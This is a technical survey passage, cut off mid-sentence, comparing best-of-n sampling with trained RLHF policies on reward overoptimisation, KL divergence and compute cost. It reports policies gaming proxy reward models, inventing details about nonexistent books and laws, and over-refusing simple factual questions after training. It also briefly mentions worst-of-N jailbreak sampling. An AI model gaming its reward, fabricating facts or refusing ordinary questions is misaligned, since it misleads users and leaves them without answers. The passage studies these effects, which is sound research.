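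Gao and colleagues gave both possibilities as reasons not to compare methods by KL. In their original paper, they wrote that some changes raise KL without affecting either reward. In the conference version (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), they wrote only that such changes may exist. The greeting example shows that such changes can exist, but nobody measured how much of PPO's divergence in these experiments came from them.

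Gui and colleagues also object that the KL divergence of a trained policy is difficult to estimate from a limited number of samples because the space of possible responses is so large. A policy trained against such an estimate may also learn to exploit its errors. Best-of-n avoids these problems because it neither estimates KL nor optimises against it. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

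Two KL scales labelled in nats can be incomparable if they use different estimators. Coste and colleagues calculated the KL for best-of-n from its formula but estimated it for PPO as half the average squared log-ratio, because the ordinary average log-ratio is noisy and can be negative. They note that the two scales differ. The squared estimate is accurate for small changes but grows too quickly for large ones. If the log-ratio covers the whole response, the estimate is at least half the square of the true KL, so a reading of 150, where their PPO plots end, would mean a true KL of at most 17.3 nats. If they instead applied the estimator to each token and added the results, the distortion would probably be smaller.

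None of this affects the theorem that the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward at a given true KL. KL also remains useful for comparing runs of a single method. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy, reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. The larger policy gained less because it started with a higher gold reward, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost equal for the two policies.

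OpenAI's earlier post had already reported that best-of-n gains more reward than PPO per nat of KL divergence when the divergence is small. This is a real advantage if PPO's extra divergence damages abilities that the reward does not measure. But if the extra divergence is mostly harmless changes in wording, PPO looks worse on the KL plot because of changes that users would not mind. Gold reward alone can't distinguish these cases.

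### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of proxy training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold reward, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons did. More data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but they found no simple law for the effect.

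In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A data set of M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses, and it reveals nothing about any others. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the responses in the data could be useful. The best of m normally distributed rewards exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2·log m). Combining this with the earlier limit of σ√(2K) for a KL budget K gives

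gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A data set that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses comes within a factor of √2 of this bound when K and the amount of relevant data are large. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). For best-of-n, whose divergence is about log n − 1, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

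Their theory explains why gains stop but not why gold reward falls. The proxy in their construction is the average gold reward given the data, so a higher expected proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Optimising beyond the limit of the data therefore neither raises nor lowers expected gold reward. The decline in experiments comes from errors that are absent from this ideal proxy.

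To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and paired these responses to form as many as 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward achievable with each proxy.

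They measured this peak with best-of-n and with idealised tilting. Best-of-n used n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Idealised tilting averages the gold reward over all 8,192 responses, using the weights of soft best-of-n. This approximates the tilted policy without training. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that a straight line in √(log M) explains.

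| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Idealised tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which have R² values of only 0.571 and 0.803 for the best-of-n results in the first row. They distinguish less well between √(log M) and log M. In the first row, log M has an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fits the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) does. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but each fit uses only ten trained proxies.

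Additional comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40%. Doubling √(log M) from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger data sets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The improvement may therefore come from the wider range of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The test prompts were also new, so every gain depended on the proxy generalising beyond its training data, which the theory represents only through p. The theory's normal distribution is also an approximation, since the gold rewards were skewed towards low values on the four prompts examined closely.

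For the comparison with RLHF, the similar columns show that peak gold reward depends on the amount of data in much the same way under best-of-n and idealised tilting. The two peaks may still differ in height, because R² measures how well a line fits, not its level. The pool of 8,192 responses also limits the tilted policy's measured divergence to 9 nats, well below what PPO can reach. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

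### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model can score millions of responses consistently, so researchers can trace a whole curve and vary one factor at a time. This cleanly measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their study, and give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match their intent.

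One riddle from their experiments shows that the gold model can be wrong in ways a person would notice. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it returned an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it returned an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the last change would appear as an improvement on a plot of gold reward.

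The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes, because they often share an architecture and pretraining data. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so the change would look like progress in the simulation. Wang and colleagues took their gold models from the same two model families as the proxies in their reinforcement learning runs. As a check, they used two judges from the unrelated Gemma family, which agreed with the gold reward on about 85% and 86% of comparisons. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91%.

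The experiments also simplify label noise. Gao and colleagues used none. Coste and colleagues reversed a fixed share of labels, so even obvious preferences could be reversed. Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which mostly reverses close decisions, and about a third of their labels changed. Neither method reproduces consistent human biases, such as a preference for longer or more confident answers, which would not average out with more data of the same kind.

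Average gold reward on ordinary prompts can also miss serious changes in behaviour. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it levelled off while policies trained against the Qwen proxy became more likely to invent details. In a separate test, they did so for 97–100% of nonexistent books, laws and places, up from 83–95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy often avoided answering instead, leaving 67–98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21% before training. The prompts used to calculate the average rarely included either kind of question.

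The policies in all these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

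## Experiments against models that were actually trained

Researchers have compared best-of-n with trained policies on real preference tasks since 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues tested it against PPO on summaries. In 2021 OpenAI used best-of-n in WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. Sessa and colleagues cite WebGPT as early evidence that best-of-n gains a lot of reward for little divergence. Later studies trained several baselines and traced whole reward–KL curves.

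### Controlled decoding against PPO, DPO and IPO

Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding and best-of-n with policies trained by PPO and by online versions of DPO and IPO. The reference policy was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The tasks were to write longer replies in Reddit conversations, more helpful and harmless replies, and better summaries of Reddit posts. In online DPO and IPO, the policy writes two responses to each prompt during training, and the reward determines which one counts as preferred. All the methods therefore used the same reward, which removes a common difference between DPO and best-of-n. The researchers varied the strength of regularisation over several training runs and considered only divergences below 10 nats, because policies beyond that showed clear signs of overfitting.

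In the length task, the reward was the logarithm of the number of tokens, so errors in a reward model could not affect the result. Best-of-n and blockwise selection had the best curves, and tokenwise controlled decoding also beat all three trained baselines. The ceiling theorem doesn't strictly apply because the plot shows average length rather than its logarithm, but PPO's weaker results on such a simple reward suggest that it was not fully optimised.

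For helpfulness and harmlessness, a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each method's replies with those of the reference policy. Best-of-n had the highest win rates at a given divergence. Blockwise selection came second, well ahead of PPO and IPO, while tokenwise decoding was little better than these trained baselines. On summaries, best-of-n again came first, followed by blockwise selection and then IPO, the only trained baseline. Mudgal and colleagues plot these results without tabulating the win rates, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. They also used the KL formula for best-of-n, which can only understate best-of-n's lead.

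They then applied blockwise selection to a DPO model. With k = 8, this did about as well as blockwise selection from the reference policy with k = 32. They estimated the total divergence at about 5 nats by adding 2.5 nats for DPO and 2.5 for selection, but the divergences of successive steps don't simply add up. If both steps tilt by the same normally distributed reward, two tilts of 2.5 nats make a total of 10 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the tilt. The combined method's true curve may therefore lie further to the right than the plot shows.

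### Equal divergence and highest reward can favour different methods

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO against the same reward models, which they trained on human comparisons. The policies were a 770-million-parameter T5 model for Reddit summaries and PaLM 2-XXS for helpful dialogue. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the results. For PPO, they tried five values of β on summaries and up to seven on dialogue, and trained each run for 20,000 steps.

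The table gives average T5-XXL scores for policies optimised against a single reward model. Best-of-n used n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue, which correspond to KL divergences of at most 3.2 and 2.5 nats. PPO reached much higher divergences.

| Task and size of reward model | Best-of-n | Best PPO run | PPO with the smallest β tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | −0.24 | −0.40 (β = 0.1) | −1.78 (β = 0.01) |
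| Summaries, 770M | 0.28 | 1.51 (β = 0.03) | 1.43 (β = 0.01) |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.59 | 1.73 (β = 0.01) | 1.73 (β = 0.01) |
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.60 | 1.43 (β = 0.1) | −0.35 (β = 0.025) |
| Dialogue, 770M | 0.73 | 1.83 (β = 0.05) | 1.51 (β = 0.025) |
| Dialogue, 3B | 0.81 | 2.32 (β = 0.025) | 2.25 (β = 0.01) |

In five of the six rows, PPO's best run scored far above best-of-n. With the smallest reward model on summaries, best-of-64 beat every PPO run, and the run with the smallest β scored lower than the one with the largest (−0.97). PPO can move much further from the reference model than best-of-n can at practical values of n, which helps when the reward model is good and hurts when it is poor. A plot limited to small divergences would leave out most of PPO's gains as well as its worst failures.

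The T5-XXL scores may overstate PPO's performance, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the proxies and may share their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, which was not trained on that data, to compare responses from policies trained against the 3B reward models. Its comparisons showed more cases in which PPO's win rate fell as divergence grew.

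The reward model also made a large difference. Averaging five 3B reward models with different pretraining seeds raised best-of-64's score on summaries from 0.59 to 0.83, and PPO's score at β = 0.01 from 1.73 to 2.37. A PPO baseline with a single reward model can therefore understate what PPO achieves with a better one.

### Why a trained baseline can lose

A trained model π only approximates the tilted policy π*. If both have the same KL divergence from the reference, the trained model's expected reward is lower by β·KL(π‖π*). For example, if β is 0.05 and KL(π‖π*) is 10 nats, the difference is 0.5.

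Training may stop too early. Coste and colleagues plotted a single run's reward and divergence as training proceeded. Eisenstein and colleagues object to such curves because longer training might find a policy with more reward at the same divergence. They instead trained a separate model for each β, roughly to convergence. The formula for the tilted policy gives a way to check convergence, since at the optimum r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] has the same value, β·log Z(x), for every response to a prompt. If it varies between responses, the policy has not reached the optimum.

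Researchers often put little effort into tuning the baseline. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained PPO with a software library's default settings for a sentiment experiment. For summaries, they compared best-of-n at n = 100 with PPO at β = 0.05, which they called equivalent. But the β equivalent to a given n depends on the reward scale. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, PPO's target, the tilted policy, has the same KL divergence from the reference policy as best-of-100 when β ≈ 0.37σ, so a β of 0.05 is equivalent only if σ is about 0.13. With a larger σ, PPO's target is further from the reference policy than best-of-100 is.

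Estimating KL from samples adds another source of error. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a 500-token loop with a log-ratio of 4 nats per token. These loops add 2 nats to the policy's divergence, but a sample of 512 responses has a 60% chance of containing none. Both the training penalty and the reported divergence can miss such failures.

Training also uses one β for all prompts. This maximises average reward at a given average divergence, but it doesn't maximise win rate. Suppose that rewards are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 2 on the rest. With β = 1, the exact tilted policy has divergences of 0.125 and 2 nats on the two groups, and its average win rate is 78%. Best-of-n has the same divergence on every prompt. At the tilted policy's average divergence of 1.06 nats, n is about 7 and the win rate is about 87%. Even perfect training would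 therefore have a lower win rate than best-of-n in this example, although its average reward gain would be higher, at 2.1 against about 1.7.

### How much the training algorithm matters

If optimisation error explains much of the gap, a better training algorithm should help. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested an alternative to PPO called KLQ. It learns an action-value function, which estimates the future reward, net of the KL penalty, from choosing each possible next token. KLQ writes this function as

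Q(s, a) = β·log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s),

where s is the prompt and the response so far, a is the next token, and V is a learned value for s. Fitting Q to the observed returns also changes the policy, so KLQ needs no separate policy objective.

Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models with KLQ and PPO on Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, using several values of β for each algorithm. Each run took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. The two algorithms' reward–KL curves nearly coincided, and the remaining differences appeared to be mostly noise. This was a good result for KLQ, because the settings had been tuned for PPO.

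The result suggests that the choice between KLQ and PPO matters less than the reward model or the value of β. But Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ's updates match those of a modified form of PPO, so the study compared two related methods. It didn't include best-of-n or an estimate of the ideal curve, so both algorithms may have fallen short of that curve by the same amount.

GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every β on both tasks, even though the two methods had similar rewards and divergences. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because each comparison used only 32 prompts, which gives a standard error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, and the same prompts were reused for every β. If the preference is real, it reflects something that neither reward nor KL measured.

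### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several methods use distillation, training a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution with one response per prompt instead of n. This distribution is a reasonable training target because best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate.

The simplest approach is supervised training on the winning responses, which makes no direct use of the losing ones. Gui and colleagues found that this improved only slightly on the reference policy, and Amini and colleagues could not get a good balance between reward and divergence with it.

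BoNBoN, the method proposed by Gui and colleagues, uses the best and worst of n responses. Its loss is

−α·E[log π(y_b|x)] + (1−α)·E[(h − g)²],

where y_b and y_w are the best and worst responses, and

h = log[π(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x)] − log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)].

The target g is the average value of h under the best-of-n policy. That policy's log-ratio for a response of rank Q is log n + (n−1)·log Q. The average of log Q is −1/n for the best response and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst, so

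g = (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

For n = 8, g is 18.15. Choosing n sets the strength of optimisation, so there is no β to tune. The first term is necessary because, without it, the model could reach the target by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability fell further. In practice, the lost probability tended to move to very long responses. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which gave the two terms roughly equal influence.

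They describe the best-of-n policy as a minimiser of both terms, but it doesn't exactly minimise the second, which pushes every pair towards the same gap even though the gap varies under best-of-n. For n = 2 and continuous ranks, the second term's minimiser is the reference policy tilted by exp(2Q). That policy wins 65.7% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, whereas best-of-2 wins 66.7% at 0.19 nats. The tilted policy lies exactly on the optimal win-rate curve, so the mismatch does no harm in this case.

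Amini and colleagues' method, variational best-of-n, minimises KL(π‖π⁽ⁿ⁾), the trained policy's divergence from the best-of-n distribution. A lower bound on their objective has the familiar form

(n−1)·E[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref),

where F⁻(y) is the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores strictly lower than y. PPO can optimise the objective once F⁻ has been estimated from a fixed set of reference responses to each prompt. Since n appears only as a weight, increasing it requires no further samples.

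Estimates of the reward distribution from 250 samples never differed significantly from those based on 600. However, the test was not very sensitive. Even with five samples, which allow only six possible values of F⁻, it detected a difference on only 6% of prompts. Errors matter most for poor responses, where log F⁻ changes quickly.

Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, minimises a weighted average of the KL divergences in both directions between the model π and the best-of-n distribution π⁽ⁿ⁾. KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π) encourages the model to cover everything best-of-n might produce, and KL(π‖π⁽ⁿ⁾) discourages responses that best-of-n would rarely return. In an experiment with n = 8 on news summaries, weighting the two equally kept both low, and the responses ranked about as high as when training minimised only KL(π‖π⁽ⁿ⁾).

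BOND can also work in rounds. Taking the better of two best-of-2 responses is the same as best-of-4 from the original policy, so ten perfect rounds of imitating best-of-2 would give best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, draws two responses from a slowly updated copy of the policy and one from the current policy. The current policy's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both others, and 0 otherwise. For a response at the copy's median, this happens a quarter of the time, so the average reward is −log 2, which equals the median's log-rank. At the 10th percentile, the average reward is −2.25 and the log-rank is −2.30.

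### How the imitators compare with trained baselines

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ran REINFORCE with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and J-BOND had a better reward–KL curve than any of the four runs. By the ceiling theorem, the REINFORCE runs fell short of the ideal by at least J-BOND's lead, apart from sampling error. The comparison did not include best-of-n itself.

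Amini and colleagues compared variational best-of-n with PPO, DPO and BoNBoN at generating positive film reviews. They used a GPT-2 model, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They counted how many points on the Pareto front came from each trained method. A point is on the front if no other point beats it on both divergence and performance.

| Method | Share of front, win rate against KL | Share of front, average reward against KL |
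|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO had far more points than PPO on the win-rate front but far fewer on the average-reward front, so changing the metric reverses their order. The shares also depend on how many settings the researchers ran for each method, and don't measure the distance between curves. Best-of-n did best in both plots, but the researchers calculated its win rates and divergences from the usual formulas instead of measuring them.

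The Reddit summarisation experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as judge. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but the two were similar at 0.75 and 1, so a comparison at a single temperature could have shown either a clear gap or almost none. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the lower temperatures. PPO was tested with only one value of β, so the gap doesn't show that variational best-of-n would beat a tuned PPO model.

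### Response length and other changes that KL misses

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data set, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and n = 8. They used an open reward model to relabel the human comparisons and to evaluate the results. They trained DPO and IPO either on the original responses or on the best and worst of eight new ones, with at least four values of β in each case.

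BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the reference policy, close to the 88.9% that theory predicts for best-of-8. DPO and IPO reached similar win rates only with settings that changed the responses much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. BoNBoN and best-of-8 changed length far less, but the estimated KL divergences did not reflect these differences.

For example, suppose the reference policy stops with probability 1/4 after each sentence, so its responses average four sentences. A policy that stops with probability 1/8 but is otherwise identical averages eight. Its divergence from the reference is only 0.39 nats, less than the 0.64 nats the formula gives for best-of-4. A reader would notice the doubled length immediately, but so small a divergence would be hard to see on a plot that extends to 10 nats.

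Best-of-n can lengthen responses too, if the reward model scores longer ones higher, but only by a limited amount. If reward and length are roughly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and the standard deviation of length is half its mean, best-of-8 makes responses about 21% longer. Even with a correlation of 1, the increase would be 71%.

In the controlled decoding experiments, blockwise selection for helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. Mudgal and colleagues prevented this by adding a length penalty during decoding, but the win rate fell. Some of the original gain therefore depended on length, though the experiment doesn't show whether the longer replies were more useful or the judge simply preferred them.

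Eisenstein and colleagues found other changes after PPO training. In dialogue, about 50% of responses were formatted as lists after training with the ensemble or with three of its five reward models individually, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained with an ensemble doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On a third task, where the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. All members of an ensemble gave higher scores to the same features, so using ensembles did not prevent these changes. The researchers tracked these features only during PPO training, so the results don't show whether best-of-n with the same reward models would have changed them less.

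### What each comparison held equal

The studies differ in what they matched, and only some of them include best-of-n.

| Study | Trained baselines | Best-of-n included | Same reward source | β varied | Judge | Length matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues, dialogue | PPO, DPO, IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate language model | No |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Larger reward model; separate language model | No |
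| Gui and colleagues | DPO, IPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward model that labelled the data | No, but measured |
| Amini and colleagues, summaries | PPO, DPO | Yes | Yes for PPO | Not for PPO | Larger reward model | No |
| Sessa and colleagues, Gemma 7B | REINFORCE | No | Yes | Yes | Training reward model | No |
| Brown and colleagues | PPO | No | Yes | Yes | Separate language model | No |

Comparisons between best-of-n and a trained policy should use the same reward model for both, even when the alternatives are equally accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues' 3B reward models for summaries all predicted human preferences correctly about 71% of the time. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds scored the same 64 responses, their top choices matched only 26% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 when scored by the model used to choose, but only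 to 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. If the two methods use different reward models, or if one of those models is also used to judge the results, differences between the reward models can look like differences between the methods.

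## Compute cost and current practice

Two methods with the same KL divergence can require very different amounts of compute. Best-of-n generates and scores n responses for every prompt, while a trained policy generates only one but has to be trained first. In their paper on reward shaping, Wang and colleagues write that training commits a model to one set of preferences, which is hard to change afterwards, while inference-time methods can switch rewards without retraining.

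### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose that training costs T, generating a response costs g and scoring it costs s. Best-of-n then costs n·(g + s) per query and the trained policy costs g, so training becomes cheaper after

Q = T / [(n−1)·g + n·s]

queries. For T, take the 320 GPU-days that Stiennon and colleagues spent on reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, which is 27.6 million GPU-seconds. Assume that generating a response takes one GPU-second and scoring it takes 0.1, since a reward model reads the whole response in a single pass.

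| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Extra GPU-seconds per query | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 23 million |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.4 | 8.1 million |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16.6 | 1.7 million |
| 64 | 3.17 | 69.4 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,099 | 25,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66,000 | 420 |

At large n, the break-even point is inversely proportional to n. Since n grows exponentially with the KL divergence, each additional nat divides the break-even point by about 2.7. A service that answers a million queries a day would recover the cost of training within two days if it would otherwise use best-of-16. For a researcher who needs 1,000 answers, training would save money only if n were above about 25,000.

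Cheaper hardware doesn't change these figures, because Q is a ratio of two amounts of compute. We can also measure training compute by the number of responses it could generate. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses. If generating, scoring and learning from each one takes four times as much compute as generating it, training takes as much compute as generating eight million responses. The break-even point for best-of-16 is then about 480,000 queries, whatever the size of the model.

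Tuning raises the break-even point. Five training runs with different values of β, as in some of the experiments described earlier, would raise it from 1.7 million to 8.3 million queries at n = 16. Each new reward also needs another training run. If 1,000 groups of users each had their own reward model, each group would have to send 1.7 million queries before training a separate policy for it took less compute than best-of-n. Both PPO and best-of-n need a reward model, so the compute for it cancels out when comparing them, but DPO doesn't need one.

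The calculation assumes that the two methods' answers are equally good and equally long. Lambert notes that heavy reinforcement learning often makes models write longer responses, which tend to perform better. Suppose the reference model answers in 500 tokens and the trained model in 8,000. One trained response then takes as much compute as 16 reference responses, and best-of-14 uses less compute on every query, even with scoring included. Training would never save compute overall, so it would be worthwhile only if the trained model's answers were better.

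### Sampling until a response passes

Best-of-n generates all n responses even if the first is excellent. Rewind-and-repeat instead draws responses one at a time and returns the first whose reward reaches a threshold. If each draw passes with probability w, the average number of draws is 1/w.

The method's output follows the reference policy restricted to passing responses, each of which becomes 1/w times as likely. Every response it can return therefore has the same log-ratio, and the KL divergence is exactly log(1/w), the logarithm of the average number of draws. The win rate is the probability that the output beats one draw from the reference policy. That draw fails the threshold with probability 1 − w and loses. Otherwise both responses come from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to win. The win rate is therefore 1 − w/2.

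Beirami and colleagues derived these formulas to compare the method with best-of-n. The next table compares three versions of rewind-and-repeat with best-of-16, using the continuous formulas for best-of-n.

| Method | Average draws | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same KL | 6.3 | 1.84 | 92.0% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same win rate | 8.5 | 2.14 | 94.1% |
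| Rewind-and-repeat, same number of draws | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |

Best-of-16 has the higher win rate at equal KL divergence, but at equal compute rewind-and-repeat loses only about half as often as best-of-16. Rewind-and-repeat needs (n+1)/2 draws on average to match the win rate of best-of-n, and adds at most 0.31 nats of KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues also conclude that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises reward more for a given compute budget. They leave open how to design a method that does well on reward, divergence and compute together.

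Under the earlier assumptions, halving the number of draws also raises the break-even point with training from 1.7 million to 3.3 million queries, because rewind-and-repeat needs only 8.35 extra GPU-seconds per query to match the win rate of best-of-16.

The KL divergence is also easy to estimate. If the method accepts its M-th draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate. Each draw passes with probability w, so M exceeds k with probability (1−w)ᵏ and the expected sum is Σ(1−w)ᵏ/k, which equals the divergence, log(1/w). A response accepted on the fifth draw gives an estimate of 2.08 nats. Researchers can average these estimates over many queries without computing any response probabilities.

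The main drawback of rewind-and-repeat is that the number of draws per query is unpredictable. With w = 1/16, 1.6% of queries take more than 64 draws. Best-of-n can generate all its responses in parallel, whereas rewind-and-repeat saves compute only if it waits for each result, or small batch of results, before continuing. Using a single threshold for all prompts can also concentrate the draws on a few of them. If half the prompts have w = 50% and the other half w = 1%, the average is 51 draws per prompt, and the harder half accounts for 98% of all draws.

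### Training a model that will use best-of-n

If developers plan to run best-of-n on a trained policy, the usual RLHF objective is the wrong one to train it with, because that objective depends on the average reward across responses, while best-of-n returns only the best of several. Making bad responses rarer helps little when best-of-n would discard them anyway.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, include the decoding procedure in the objective. They apply the same procedure to the trained policy π and the reference policy, and maximise

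(win rate after decoding) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Both policies therefore use the same number of samples per query. The penalty covers the drift from training but not the further drift from selection.

They prove that the solution has the usual form,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β),

with a transformed reward R. Some such reward always exists, as noted earlier, so the useful result is the formula for R. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The gain in win rate from making a response slightly more likely, minus β·log(π*/π_ref), must therefore be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the tilted form, with R equal to that gain in win rate.

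Without a decoding procedure, R is the response's percentile rank under the reference policy, as in the earlier analysis of win rate. For best-of-N with continuous ranks, a response of rank u has the transformed reward

R(u) = −N²·∫ᵤ¹ [v·F(v)]ᴺ⁻¹ dv,

where F(v) is the probability that a response from the trained policy has a reference rank of at most v. R depends on the trained policy through F, and the policy depends on R, so Balashankar and colleagues solve for both by iteration.

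With a very strong KL penalty, the trained policy stays close to the reference policy and F(v) is close to v. For N = 4, R(u) is then (16/7)·u⁷ plus a constant. Moving a response from the bottom to the median adds only 0.02 to its reward, while moving it from the 90th percentile to the top adds 1.19. The log-rank reward behind ordinary best-of-n instead changes most among the lowest-ranked responses.

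The same framework covers repeated jailbreak attempts, in which an attacker samples N responses and keeps the most harmful. The appropriate reward for this "worst-of-N" case rises steeply among the worst responses and is almost flat among the best.

### The calibrate-and-transform method

Computing R exactly is infeasible for a real language model, so Balashankar and colleagues use an approximation with three steps:

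1. Calibrate the reward. They draw 100 responses from the reference policy for each training prompt and score them. A new response's calibrated reward u is the share of these that it beats, with ties counted as half.
2. Transform it. They use exp(10u) for best-of-4 and −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4. In calculations with idealised continuous models, these functions did almost as well as the optimal transformation.
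3. Train with PPO on the transformed reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The calibration adds compute to training. For 44,000 prompts with 100 samples each, it would require generating 4.4 million responses, about as many as best-of-16 generates for 275,000 queries. It also can't distinguish the top 1% of responses from the top 0.1%, because any response that beats all 100 samples gets u = 1. This limitation matters more when N is large.

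The experiments used PaLM 2-S as the policy and the larger PaLM 2-M as the judge. The baselines were PPO with the raw reward, IPO, and two methods that imitate best-of-n, BoNBoN and BOND. Compared with the best baseline, the new method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for Reddit summaries. It raised the worst-of-4 win rate for harmless dialogue by up to 5%. The typical improvement for users could be small, because these are the largest gains and the judge's choices matched human preferences only 76–78% of the time.

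The choice of transformation was not very sensitive to N. On helpful dialogue, exp(5u) did better for best-of-2 and exp(10u) for best-of-4, but both outperformed the other methods at N = 2, 4 and 32.

Calibration also helped when the trained policy gave only one response. Using u itself as the reward produced a better trade-off between win rate and KL than competing methods on both dialogue tasks, and a similar one on summarisation. It also narrowed the gap between PPO and best-of-n, which Balashankar and colleagues used as a near-optimal standard for win rate. This suggests that some of the shortfall in earlier PPO baselines came from training on raw scores, whose distribution varies from prompt to prompt, but evaluating by win rate.

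Calibrated PPO performed about as well as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that has since become common. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, which also adjusts for differences between prompts.

### An extension to several rewards

The calibrate-and-transform method is limited to procedures like best-of-n, a single reward, and win rate against a reference policy. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) remove all three restrictions in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. They train one model that can serve several preferences, each with its own reward and decoding procedure.

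An example shows why this requires a different policy. Suppose a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which favours 0, and the other's is 1 − (1−y)², which favours 1. Training on the average reward without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives 0.5, so each user gets a reward of 0.75. If each user will choose the better of two responses, the best policy spreads its responses uniformly from 0 to 1. Each user then gets 0.83 on average, compared with 0.67 under the same policy without selection. As the number of samples grows, the best policy concentrates more on the two extremes.

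Expected reward after selection isn't a simple average over the trained policy's responses, so standard GRPO can't optimise it directly. Takakura and colleagues approximate it at each training step by a quantity that is. For best-of-N, they replace the reward r(y) with

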